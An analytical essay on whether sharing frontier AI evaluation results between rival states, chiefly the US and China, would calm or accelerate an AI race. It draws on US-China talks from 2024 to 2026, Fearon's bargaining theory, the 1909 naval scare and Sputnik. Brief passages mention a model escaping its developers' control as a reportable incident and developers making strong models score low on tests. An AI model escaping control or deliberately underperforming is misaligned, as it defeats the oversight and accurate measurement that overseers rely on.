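# Revealing relative AI capabilities to a rival state through shared evaluations: the strategic effects

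## What shared AI evaluations would tell a rival

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Companies run evaluations on their own models before release, and some governments have set up bodies to run them too, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In a shared evaluation, two rival states run the test together or share the results with each other. The usual reason for doing this is safety, since every government has an interest in knowing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a power grid. But the same results would show each state how its models compare with its rival's, which may change how both states behave.

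Frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, matter most here. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next, so a state's position depends on how its best models compare with the best models elsewhere.

### Why a test of danger is a test of ability

To evaluate a model, testers choose a set of tasks, fix the conditions (which tools the model may use, how many attempts it gets, how much computing time), run the model and score the results. To test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, they might build a small computer network with known weaknesses, give the model a foothold in it and a goal, such as copying a protected file, and let it work alone. They record whether it reaches the goal and, if it fails, how many steps of the attack it completed.

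A model that often breaks into difficult networks in tests is dangerous in the wrong hands. It can also read unfamiliar code, find errors in it, plan over many steps and recover when a step fails. Software companies pay for these skills, and armed forces and intelligence services want them. Because the score measures both the danger and the skills, no one can report one without revealing the other. The same is true of biology tests, since a model that can correct a failed laboratory procedure for a poisoner can also do it for a drug company.

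Danger tests are also revealing because safety testers try to find the worst that a model could do. They give it good tools and many attempts, and often use a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A careful danger score is therefore close to the model's maximum in that field. Tests of behaviour reveal much less, since a model that refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests may be strong or weak. Two states could share only behavioural results, but they would then leave out the tests most directly relevant to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

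Suppose that state A's best model completes 60 of 100 cyber tasks and state B's completes 35. Both now know who leads on this test. The difference between two states' best models in tested ability is the capability gap, and analysts often express it in months of lag. State A can make that conversion from its own files: if its models passed 35 tasks eight months ago, B is about eight months behind. State B has never reached 60. Unless A's older scores are available, B can only guess at the time it needs by extending its own past progress forward. So a single exchange of scores may tell the leader, the state with the more capable models, rather more than it tells the trailing state. (Published estimates of the US-China gap already exist, and how far any test can capture the true one is a separate difficulty.)

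### Three things a state may learn

One thing a rival would learn from shared evaluations is how capable its own models are. Its government may not already know, because private companies build most frontier models and weak tests understate what a model can do. A better test from the other state may reveal abilities that nobody at home had noticed.

A state can work out the gap between its own AI capabilities and its rival's if it knows both. It can learn much about the rival's capabilities without the rival's consent. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters its developer has published. Companies advertise their models' scores, and spies presumably supply some of the rest.

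A state can hardly learn by such means that its rival also knows how capable both sides' models are. If Beijing obtained secret American scores and found its own models a year behind, Washington would not know that Beijing knew. Beijing could still claim near-equality, and Washington could still play down its lead. An official exchange of results ends both pretences, because each government has seen the figures and knows that the other has too. Game theorists call this common knowledge. In bargaining, threats and offers then rest on numbers that neither side can easily dispute, and bluffing becomes much harder.

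Does the trailing state calm down or speed up once it knows that it is behind? Does the leader, once sure of its lead, feel free to slow down and take more care, or does it press its advantage?

There are four main positions on these questions. Some hold that rivals who cannot see each other's progress assume the worst, so accurate figures calm a race by removing the fear of a hidden breakthrough. Others hold that proof of lagging gives the trailing state a reason to spend more and cut corners on safety. Defenders of secrecy worry that the weaker side invites pressure or even attack by revealing its weakness, and think it may be safer while its rival is in doubt. People who build mathematical models of races say the effect depends above all on how large the gap turns out to be.

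### The US-China talks, 2024 to 2026

Neither the United States nor China has announced any exchange of test results on its best models. But the two governments have begun to talk about AI risk, and in November 2026 the American description of those talks included testing for the first time.

The United States and China held their first intergovernmental meeting on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained of US technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

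President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, from CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University. By July, officials were planning a first session for September, before Xi's return visit. It would be the first such dialogue under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which relied on Reuters.

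*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials argued that same month that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. These officials favour dialogue partly because discussing AI's dangers also reveals a country's strengths. Chinese officials could reason the same way about what they might learn from the Americans.

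The September session took place in New York on the 20th, during a round of trade negotiations. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, opposite Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI talks in one sentence, after the trade news. Four days later, China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Judging by the published names, the participants were trade officials rather than people who test models.

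Xi's state visit to Washington, from 23 to 25 September, made this a standing arrangement. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists it seventh of eight. The two sides would set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese one, is nearly identical, except that it uses "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, because Trump dislikes the older term, and promises the next exchange "by" November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the same White House timetable.

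Neither text mentions evaluations. The Associated Press judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, in a report ABC News carried as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). It reported that some experts still thought the working-level channels important, including a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. On 28 September a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that China was willing to keep up exchanges with the United States but saw the United Nations as the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

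The fullest Chinese preview of the November agenda is 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account with ties to China's state broadcaster. Its writer had spoken to people involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side. They explained that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The preview sets out three possible directions:

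- a common way of classifying and grading AI risks, beginning with what counts as a "major" risk or a serious loss of control;
- rules for the incident channel, covering which events a state must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it does not;
- a wider framework for AI governance, in which China takes a full part and more countries have a voice.

Sharing test results is not on this list, but the incident channel could still reveal something about capabilities. If one state reports that a model has escaped its developers' control, the other learns that its rival has a model capable of escaping. How much it learns would depend on which details the rules require, and there is no sign that the two governments have settled this.

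### Methods and results

On 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, Bessent gave the clearest American account of the dialogue. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release".

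Bessent spoke only of best practices, which are testing methods, such as what dangers to test for, how many attempts to give a model, how to elicit its full ability, and what score should delay a release. Two governments could agree on all of these without sharing any scores. Each would then know how the other tests, but would be as uncertain as before about the gap between their models.

Exchanging methods might still make it easier to exchange results later. States can't usefully compare scores from two different tests, so any later comparison requires a common one. If both states adopted a common test and companies on each side published their scores on it, the gap in capabilities would become easier to see, even without an agreement to reveal it. A state that adopts a better test from its rival may also learn something about its own models. These are only possibilities. Bessent was describing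 what he expected from a dialogue that had barely begun, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The mood was warm, but *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over American limits on advanced AI chips, which the US Commerce Department had tightened three days earlier. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

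Bessent gave the American account on television the next day, as reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne, 2026). He said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, a broader promise than the one made in Lima about nuclear weapons. He also said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, and that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips. Bessent, who heads the American side in these talks, thus already treats the US lead as a fact and as something to defend, although no shared test has confirmed it. One interview is weak evidence of what Washington would do with confirmed figures.

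It is unclear whether the formal November round took place. Neither the Chinese account of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions a session of the dialogue or any exchange on testing. On 24 November the Chinese news outlet Caixin ran a commentary by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in which a photo caption still gave November as the date of the coming round. Officials may have met without announcing it, the leaders' conversation may have replaced the session, or the session may have been postponed. Abiri proposed that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which again concerns rules rather than scores. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

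## The case that knowing the gap calms a race

Advocates of openness between rivals often argue that fear of what a rival might have drives a race more than what the rival actually has. Bessent made this argument around his September 2026 meeting with He Lifeng, saying that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the US-China talks as an attempt at confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications and visits, meant to reduce fear and misreading between rivals. She points out that the proposed talks would not change the balance of AI power or restrain either side's innovation. If the talks work, it will be by changing what each government believes about the other.

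Bessent was talking about warnings of AI incidents, not test scores. The case for sharing scores applies the same reasoning to capabilities, starting with how a government plans when it does not know how capable its rival's AI is.

### Planning for the worst case

Defence planners tend to act on the most alarming estimate they find plausible, because underestimating a rival may lose a war, while overestimating it wastes money.

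Suppose state A leads state B in AI, and analysts in both states know only that B is between 2 and 10 months behind. A has a new model that needs five months of safety testing before release. If B is only 2 months behind, it will overtake A during the tests, so A's planner assumes a 2-month gap, tests for two months and releases the model. But B is actually 6 months behind, so A skipped three months of testing unnecessarily. It could have finished the tests and still released first. If every whole number from 2 to 10 is equally likely, the planner is right to stop at two months in one case out of nine. In the other eight, A could test for longer, and in five of those it could finish testing and still be ahead.

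B's planners fear the opposite end of the range, so they assume that B is 10 months behind, buy more chips and shorten their own tests. A's analysts see the spending but not the reasoning behind it, and lower their estimate of B's lag to between 1 and 9 months. A now plans for a lead of only 1 month and cuts its testing again. Both governments have acted prudently, but each has given the other more reason for fear. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave another less safe.

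The true figure would help both planners, because they fear opposite ends of the range. A would learn that it is 6 months ahead rather than 2, and B that it is 6 months behind rather than 10. This is probably the best argument for revealing the gap, but it depends on both governments actually planning for the worst.

### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

Without a special arrangement, two states often fail to exchange the truth even when both would gain from it. Fearon (1995) explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, where he asked why states fight at all, given that war is costly and they could in principle agree on the same outcome without it.

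In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think the chances of victory are even, each expects to get $30 from fighting, which is half of the $100 minus the $20 cost. Both would then prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. But if each is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from fighting and will accept no less, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, smaller disagreements still leave room for a bargain, as long as the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 140 per cent.

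Fearon argued that fully rational states with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from something only one side knows. Both could gain by sharing it. But a government that wants a better deal has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and one that fears attack has a reason to conceal its capabilities if revealing them would leave it vulnerable. Rivals understand this and discount what they hear. In Fearon's model, a state that loses nothing by making an announcement will always choose the one that wins it the most, true or not, so the other state learns nothing from it.

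An AI race has drawbacks for both sides, and both might prefer to slow down on agreed terms. But if each government believes it is about to pull ahead, neither will accept terms that the other thinks fair. A shared test would make it harder for either side to exaggerate its capabilities, since a weak model cannot earn a high score. It would be less useful against concealment, because developers can make a strong model score low.

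Test scores also don't measure how much a state is willing to suffer for what is at stake, which Fearon thought just as important as relative power. He showed that states can agree completely about their relative power and still go to war because one misjudges the other's willingness to suffer. Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), replied that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, it would be hard to credit any particular peace to better information. Fearon's second explanation for war, that states cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain, is a separate problem, and the essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives it more weight than private information in a race to superintelligence.

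### Reassurance and Open Skies

The American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin made reassurance central to arms control in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. They argued that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, and that any military cooperation that serves this interest counts as arms control, even if nobody gives up a weapon. Surprise attack worried them most. If each side suspects that the other is about to strike, each has a reason to strike first, and the suspicion alone can start the war. A state can remove that reason by proving that it is not preparing an attack, so it may become safer by making itself easier to watch.

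President Dwight Eisenhower had already offered the Soviet Union an arrangement of this kind. At the Geneva summit in July 1955 he made a proposal, later known as Open Skies, that the two countries give each other complete plans of their military establishments and let each other's aircraft photograph them from the air. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev saw it as a licence to spy, and his government rejected it. The Soviet Union was the weaker nuclear power and much more secretive, so it would have revealed more than it learned. The United States later gathered much of the information without permission, using spy planes and satellites, and found that the Soviet missile lead Americans had come to fear did not exist.

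The pictures calmed some American fears, as the theory predicts. But Soviet leaders had seen little benefit in calming those fears, and both sides must agree to an exchange.

### The naval scare of 1909

Half a century earlier, Britain had gone through a complete cycle of worst-case planning against a rival that published its plans. Britain and Germany were racing to build dreadnoughts, large battleships that made older ones obsolete. German law set a public timetable for building them, and the British Admiralty expected Germany to have no more than 13 by the spring of 1912. In autumn 1908 it began receiving reports that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of the timetable. It now feared that Germany would have 17 by that spring, and possibly 21, against Britain's 18. Matthew Seligmann's historical study *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* reconstructs what the Admiralty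 knew.

Britain knew a good deal about German shipbuilding. Captain Herbert Heath, the British naval attaché in Berlin, reported in October that German yards seemed to have the contracts for two battleships at least six months early, before the German parliament had voted the money. The following February, Sir Trevor Dawson, an executive of the arms firm Vickers who also gathered intelligence for the Admiralty, went to the Schichau shipyard in Danzig. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked out on the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship that was not due to be ordered until April. He also learned that Krupp, which made Germany's heavy naval guns, was buying unusual amounts of nickel, an ingredient of guns and armour.

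These reports were largely correct. At the end of March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German building programme, admitted to the Reichstag that he had promised two contracts early, saying he had done it to get a better price. The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would also be finished early. German yards took 36 to 40 months to complete a large ship, partly because armour plate arrived late from a monopoly supplier and partly because the navy kept changing its designs. Neither ship entered service early. In the spring of 1912 Germany had ten dreadnoughts, and it did not reach 21 until after the First World War had begun.

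Britain had ordered two dreadnoughts in 1908. The navy's professional chiefs then threatened to resign unless the government acted on their warnings, and crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". For 1909 the government asked for four ships and the power to order four more if they proved necessary, and in July it decided to build the second four as well. Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates, includes a question in which a member of parliament recalled that the prime minister had justified the second four only by the possibility that Germany would have 17 ships in 1912 instead of 13. Germany did not reach 17, so on this account Britain built four battleships to guard against a larger German fleet that never appeared.

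By July, moreover, Germany had denied the story. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the Commons on 29 March that Germany had declared that it would not speed up its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912 (Hansard, 1909). Grey believed the declaration was sincere, but warned that it left the German government free to change its mind. The Admiralty had just caught Tirpitz ordering ships early, which he had always denied doing. "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!" wrote Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the navy. Fearon's model predicts a similar reaction to an assurance that a state can give without sacrificing anything. The US-China talks face a similar difficulty. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) lists mistrust among the obstacles to a warning system for AI incidents.

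The scare doesn't fit the theory perfectly. Britain panicked after learning something true, which suggests that a little accurate information can be more frightening than none. British officials also worried about Germany's capacity to build more ships, not only the ones already under construction. Gerald Spicer, a Foreign Office clerk, wrote that what mattered was "what they can do when the need arises", not what the Germans said they had built or intended to build. A full exchange of building figures might have shown that the two suspicious ships were on an ordinary schedule, but it would not have shown how fast Krupp could work in an emergency. A test of AI models has the same limitation, since it measures the models a state already has and gives little indication of how quickly it could build better ones.

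### Talks on exchanging naval figures

In the same speech Grey proposed that the two admiralties exchange figures on spending and construction directly, perhaps through their naval attachés, so that each could say it knew what the other was doing. At the time, news of German building reached him through the German foreign office and the German ambassador, and he passed it on to the Admiralty. He thought information relayed this way would never dispel suspicion, and he could think of no way to end the scares other than direct exchange.

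The two governments discussed the idea for at least three years. Captain Hugh Watson, who became attaché in Berlin in August 1910, recommended an exchange to Tirpitz and to every other senior official he met. *Pulling Away from the Precipice* (Seligmann, 2024) recounts that the Foreign Office reprimanded him for meddling in politics and the Admiralty disowned him. In November 1910, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, did give Britain the official completion dates of German ships.

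In the spring of 1911 Bethmann Hollweg publicly accepted the idea of an exchange but rejected any limit on armaments. William Peel, a sceptical member of parliament, asked Grey what use the figures would be without a limit. Grey answered that an exchange would reduce spending to the extent that it removed distrust (Hansard, 1911). The same week Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, announced that both governments had agreed to the exchange in principle, as the New Zealand Evening Post's *Germany and Britain* (1911) reported.

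Britain and Germany never agreed on the details of an exchange. In January, Winston Churchill (1912), McKenna's successor, suggested to Grey that Britain wait until after the German elections to reply to a German proposal. In April he told the Commons that negotiations were still in progress (Hansard, 1912). They produced no working exchange before war broke out in 1914, so nobody tested Grey's claim that information alone would save money.

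Timing was part of the trouble, because a state that reveals its plans first gives its rival a chance to adjust its own. Peel asked in April 1911 whether the exchange would take place before or after the government presented its naval budget to parliament, and the minister declined to say (Hansard, 1911). A deeper obstacle, which Grey had identified in 1909, was that Britain would accept only an arrangement that preserved its superiority at sea, and German voters might accuse their government of helping to preserve it. *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I* (Maurer, 1997) likewise traces the failure of naval arms control to incompatible aims, because British leaders wanted to remove the German naval threat and Germany wanted a powerful fleet.

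### The argument applied to AI

The researcher Paul Christiano made a related case for openness about AI in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), which he wrote at the request of ARC Evals, a group that tested whether models were becoming capable of causing a catastrophe. He wanted the group to publish more, including its tasks, its results and descriptions of what models did well and badly. He disagreed with some people worried about AI risk, who thought such a group should keep its findings quiet because news of impressive abilities would attract investment and speed up progress.

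His main reason was that people who underestimate AI take too few precautions. Companies protect a model poorly if they think it is harmless, and governments respond mainly to the dangers they can see. He accepted that better information would attract some extra investment, but he argued that the people pushing hardest for progress already knew what the models could do, and that money spent early would use up easy gains that would otherwise come later. As "a wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing at 5 to 10 times the harm from the acceleration.

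Christiano was writing about the risk that AI systems escape human control, and about what the public, companies and governments in general should know. His estimate does not consider rival states, and one of his arguments is weaker for them. He favoured sharing partly because he expected clear information to influence governments more than it influenced AI developers. But a government that learns it is behind may respond with either new safety rules or a crash programme to catch up.

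Christiano became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, in 2024. A later reader's review of his essay concluded that evaluation results are good to share, but techniques for training the underlying models are not. Events in 2026 give some support to his view of how governments react. Chow reported that concern about AI risk rose in both Washington and Beijing after the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in April. The two governments agreed to hold talks the following month, although the release may not have been the reason.

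Jeannette Chu, one of the former US officials who defended those talks in July, focused more on US interests. A former export control attaché in Beijing, she said that talking gives Americans "visibility into where China is going" with AI and into its successes and failures. This resembles Grey's argument, but she added that a country that cuts itself off also loses the ability to understand its rival's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Chinese officials who read that remark would have good reason to ask what the Americans meant to do with China's figures. Information collected for reassurance can also help to plan an attack, and the state that shares it cannot control how its rival uses it.

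### When the truth is bad news

Sharing accurate figures calms a rival only if the figures are less threatening than the rival expected. If Germany really had been building 17 dreadnoughts for 1912, an honest exchange of figures would have confirmed the Admiralty's fears, and the ministers who wanted to build fewer ships would have lost the argument.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that a planner who already assumes the worst cannot get worse news than he has planned for. State A acts as if its lead were 2 months, and the true lead is either 2 months or longer. This reply holds where governments plan that way, as the Admiralty did. But governments also underrate their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely. If governments overrate and underrate their rivals equally often, learning the truth will alarm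 them about as often as it calms them.

The case is harder to make for the trailing state. State B was relieved to learn that it was 6 months behind because it had feared it was 10 months behind. A government that had thought it was level would be shocked by the same figure. Even a state that already knows its position may refuse to accept it. Clear-headed observers in both countries could see almost at once that Britain would win the naval race, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, and in 1914 Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or under construction against Germany's 26. German naval leaders still struggled to admit that they had lost. Better information might have saved Britain the cost of four battleships, but it would probably have changed little in Berlin, because Germany's grievance was the gap itself.

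## The case that knowing the gap speeds a race up

A government that resents being behind may try harder to catch up once it knows the exact size of the gap. People who expect this think a firm figure gives states better reasons to hurry than a vague fear does. A test result could speed up a race by proving that an ability is within reach, showing that the rival is close, supporting arguments at home for more money and looser rules, or setting a target to beat. The first two can influence a few officials who see the results in private, but budget arguments and contests for prestige usually need a wider audience.

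### Proof and closeness

Governments don't know in advance whether a research project will work, so learning that a rival has succeeded can persuade them to fund one. Suppose a government is considering a $10 billion project to build a model that can find unknown flaws in software by itself. It values such a model at $30 billion but gives the project only a one in four chance of success. The expected return is $7.5 billion, so it declines. Then a shared test shows that the rival's model can already do this, without revealing how to build it. The government raises its estimate to 60 per cent, the expected return becomes $18 billion, and it goes ahead.

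Stalin turned the Soviet Union's small atomic bomb project into a crash programme only in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Soviet spies had already sent home a good deal about the American project, so the public demonstration apparently moved him further than secret reports had, though the end of the war had also freed people and money. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, goes further and says that the revelation of the bomb's power at Hiroshima caused the Soviet Union to build its own, but the Soviet project had begun before then.

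Rivals gain the most from extra effort when they are nearly level. If state B is 12 months behind state A and skips a month of safety testing, it is still 11 months behind and has taken the risk for almost no benefit. If it is 1 month behind, the same cut draws it level. State A, with only a narrow lead, has the same reason to cut its tests short. News that the race is close therefore gives both states more reason to increase their effort and cut safety testing. The same reasoning implies that news of a wide gap should slow them down, so this mechanism is a reason to worry about disclosure when the race is close, but not about disclosure in general.

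### Money, rules and prestige

Officials, companies and armed services compete for budgets, and a foreign rival's progress is one of the best arguments they have. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the technology industry's lobbying over China to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. It notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, said that race dynamics contribute directly to lobbying for deregulation.

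A measured gap would serve these lobbies in either state. In the trailing state they could demand money to catch up, and in the leading state they could warn that the lead was shrinking. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists benchmark results among the things that already guide funders, including government agencies, when they allocate capital. But an official figure could also embarrass a lobby that relied on knowing more than everyone else. A company that warned China was a month behind would lose its argument if a joint test put the lag at nine months.

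A score also gives competitors something to beat. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026), a study of how AI developers compete on public rankings, argues that public evaluations provide "a shared target toward which to optimize". Without one, developers might spread their efforts more widely. The study found that developers can converge in overall performance while keeping different strengths, but cautions that competition and model development evolve together, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

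A ranking of states would also carry prestige, and a government might want to come first even if the practical benefit was small. If the ranking were based on tests of dangerous capabilities, a state would climb it by making its models better at cyberattacks. According to the leaderboard study, giving a capability more weight makes improving it more valuable to developers. Two governments could perhaps direct some of their rivalry into safeguards by scoring those as well.

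Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that companies already face this pressure. When one announces a breakthrough, they say, its competitors rush out their own releases and often cut short planned safety evaluations. This is plausible, but they do not document a case. Their concrete example of competition failing to protect the public is the spread of addictive recommendation algorithms, which has little to do with capability announcements.

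### Bostrom on openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the worry early, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He distinguished several things a developer might be open about, including its source code, scientific ideas, safety techniques, goals and the capabilities of its systems.

Bostrom worried most that openness would make the last stage of the race closer. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. Suppose the leader has a working system but needs six more months to design and test a way of controlling it. In a close race, any team that stops to do this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. The leader also loses the option of using a safer but weaker system, such as one that runs a hundred times slower.

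This argument is often relevant to disputes about publishing code or models, but it applies only indirectly to shared evaluations, because publishing code narrows the gap while publishing a score only reveals it. Bostrom was much less certain about the effect of openness about capabilities, which he called "mixed". It would help societies prepare and help governments see when they needed to intervene, and it might lead to more spending on safety where the danger was greatest. But in a note he described a simple model he had built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which more transparency about capabilities makes the race more dangerous on average, even if it reveals nothing that helps anyone design an AI.

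### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The American response is the best-known example of a country speeding up after proof that a rival was ahead.

The US government had expected the launch. Ryan and Keeley (2017) describe the warnings in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, a history published in the CIA's own journal. In December 1955, intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 they estimated that it could do so that year. In May, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed President Eisenhower on activity that U-2 spy planes had photographed at a second Soviet missile site. By June, the agency had told selected members of Congress that the Soviet Union was capable of launching a satellite, but it could not give them a firm launch date.

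Advisers had also warned Eisenhower that prestige was at stake. In 1955 Nelson Rockefeller, one of his special assistants, called the satellite "a race that we cannot afford to lose". But Eisenhower did not think he was in a race, and his administration chose the navy's Vanguard project, which promised better science, over an army proposal that would have been ready a year earlier.

CIA analysts wondered whether the Soviet Union might be trying to keep the United States from joining a satellite race. In April 1956 they received a report that Leonid Sedov, the lead scientist on the Soviet project, had said its satellites might not be ready in time. An agency memo concluded that Sedov might be admitting to real difficulties, or might be trying "to reduce pressure for haste in the U.S. program".

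After the launch, that pressure came from the public and from Congress. The Eisenhower Library describes a widespread belief that a country able to launch a satellite could probably also hit the United States with nuclear missiles. Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the Soviets had only "put one small ball in the air", but his attempts at reassurance backfired, according to NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone*. The editor of *Aviation Week* demanded that Americans learn the facts about the "relative positions" of the two countries. Senator Stuart Symington, who had long argued that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, called for a special session of Congress and an end to the ceiling on defence spending. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch. According to the NASA history, he saw an issue that mattered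 to the country and could advance his career and his party.

On 3 November 1957 the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, with a 508-kilogram payload that included a dog. The US Army responded by launching Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958. Eisenhower had privately asked for the army's rocket four days after the first Sputnik launch, while playing down Sputnik in public.

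Larger changes followed within a year. Before 1954 the US government had spent only $88,000 on satellite research, according to the Bill of Rights Institute. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA, to pursue new military technology. Congress raised the National Science Foundation's yearly funding from about $40 million to $134 million. The National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed in September, provided about $1 billion over four years, much of it for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. NASA opened in October with some 8,000 staff and a yearly budget of about $100 million, both taken over from an older aeronautics agency. By 1966 its budget was about $5.9 billion.

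Sputnik was only part of the cause. NASA's budget grew most after 1961, when the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit and President Kennedy committed the United States to landing on the moon. Supporters of federal aid to education had wanted a law for years. They used Sputnik to argue for one, and the word "defense" in the law's title helped them get it.

### New information or publicity?

Eisenhower had most of the information without the publicity. For almost two years he had estimates that the Soviet Union might soon launch a satellite, and he kept to the slower project. The public learned of the achievement all at once and demanded speed. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, is an even stronger example. He told a journalist that the CIA had kept senior members of Congress fully informed about Soviet rockets, including their ability to orbit a satellite,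 yet after the launch he announced that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon".

Still, some of the alarm was reasonable, because insiders learned something new from the launch. When the Soviet Union announced in August 1957 that it had tested a missile able to reach any part of the world, the CIA could neither confirm nor deny it. A satellite in orbit was much better evidence that the Soviets had a powerful rocket. Ryan and Keeley report that after the launch, a panel of missile experts advised Dulles that American experience lagged two to three years behind Soviet experience.

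The public also lacked information that might have calmed it. U-2 photographs had shown Eisenhower that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles. American Heritage goes further, saying the United States was winning both the arms race and the early space race. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* explains that Soviet rockets were larger partly because Soviet warheads were heavier, so rocket size was a poor guide to who was ahead. In November, Dulles advised Eisenhower to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but Eisenhower chose not to. Americans had seen one impressive result and had little to compare it with. A single high score on an AI test could mislead people in the same way.

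If officials speed up because of what they learn, the only remedy is to keep the figures from them. If they speed up because newspapers and legislators press them to, the two governments could exchange results confidentially, or publish a fuller comparison so that no single result is taken to represent the whole. The Sputnik case suggests that the pressure comes mainly from publicity, which favours either of these options over secrecy between the governments. But confidentiality is hard to maintain. In 1957 newspapers and a congressman accused the CIA of failing to give a warning that it had given privately. A leaked AI comparison might cause the same outcry, and the government might also be accused of hiding it.

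The publicity also affected the country that was ahead. According to Scientific American, Soviet leaders at first regarded Sputnik as a "scientific amusement" that did little for their missile programme, but the outcry in the American press convinced them to continue.

### What rivals know already

The strongest reply to these arguments is that released models, published scores and spies already give rivals most of what a shared evaluation would show them. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage in AI short-lived, and a spy who can steal a model can presumably also read its test results. Bostrom made a similar point about code and scientific ideas. If the most dangerous systems are still far off, he argued, whatever developers publish now will probably have spread by the time it matters.

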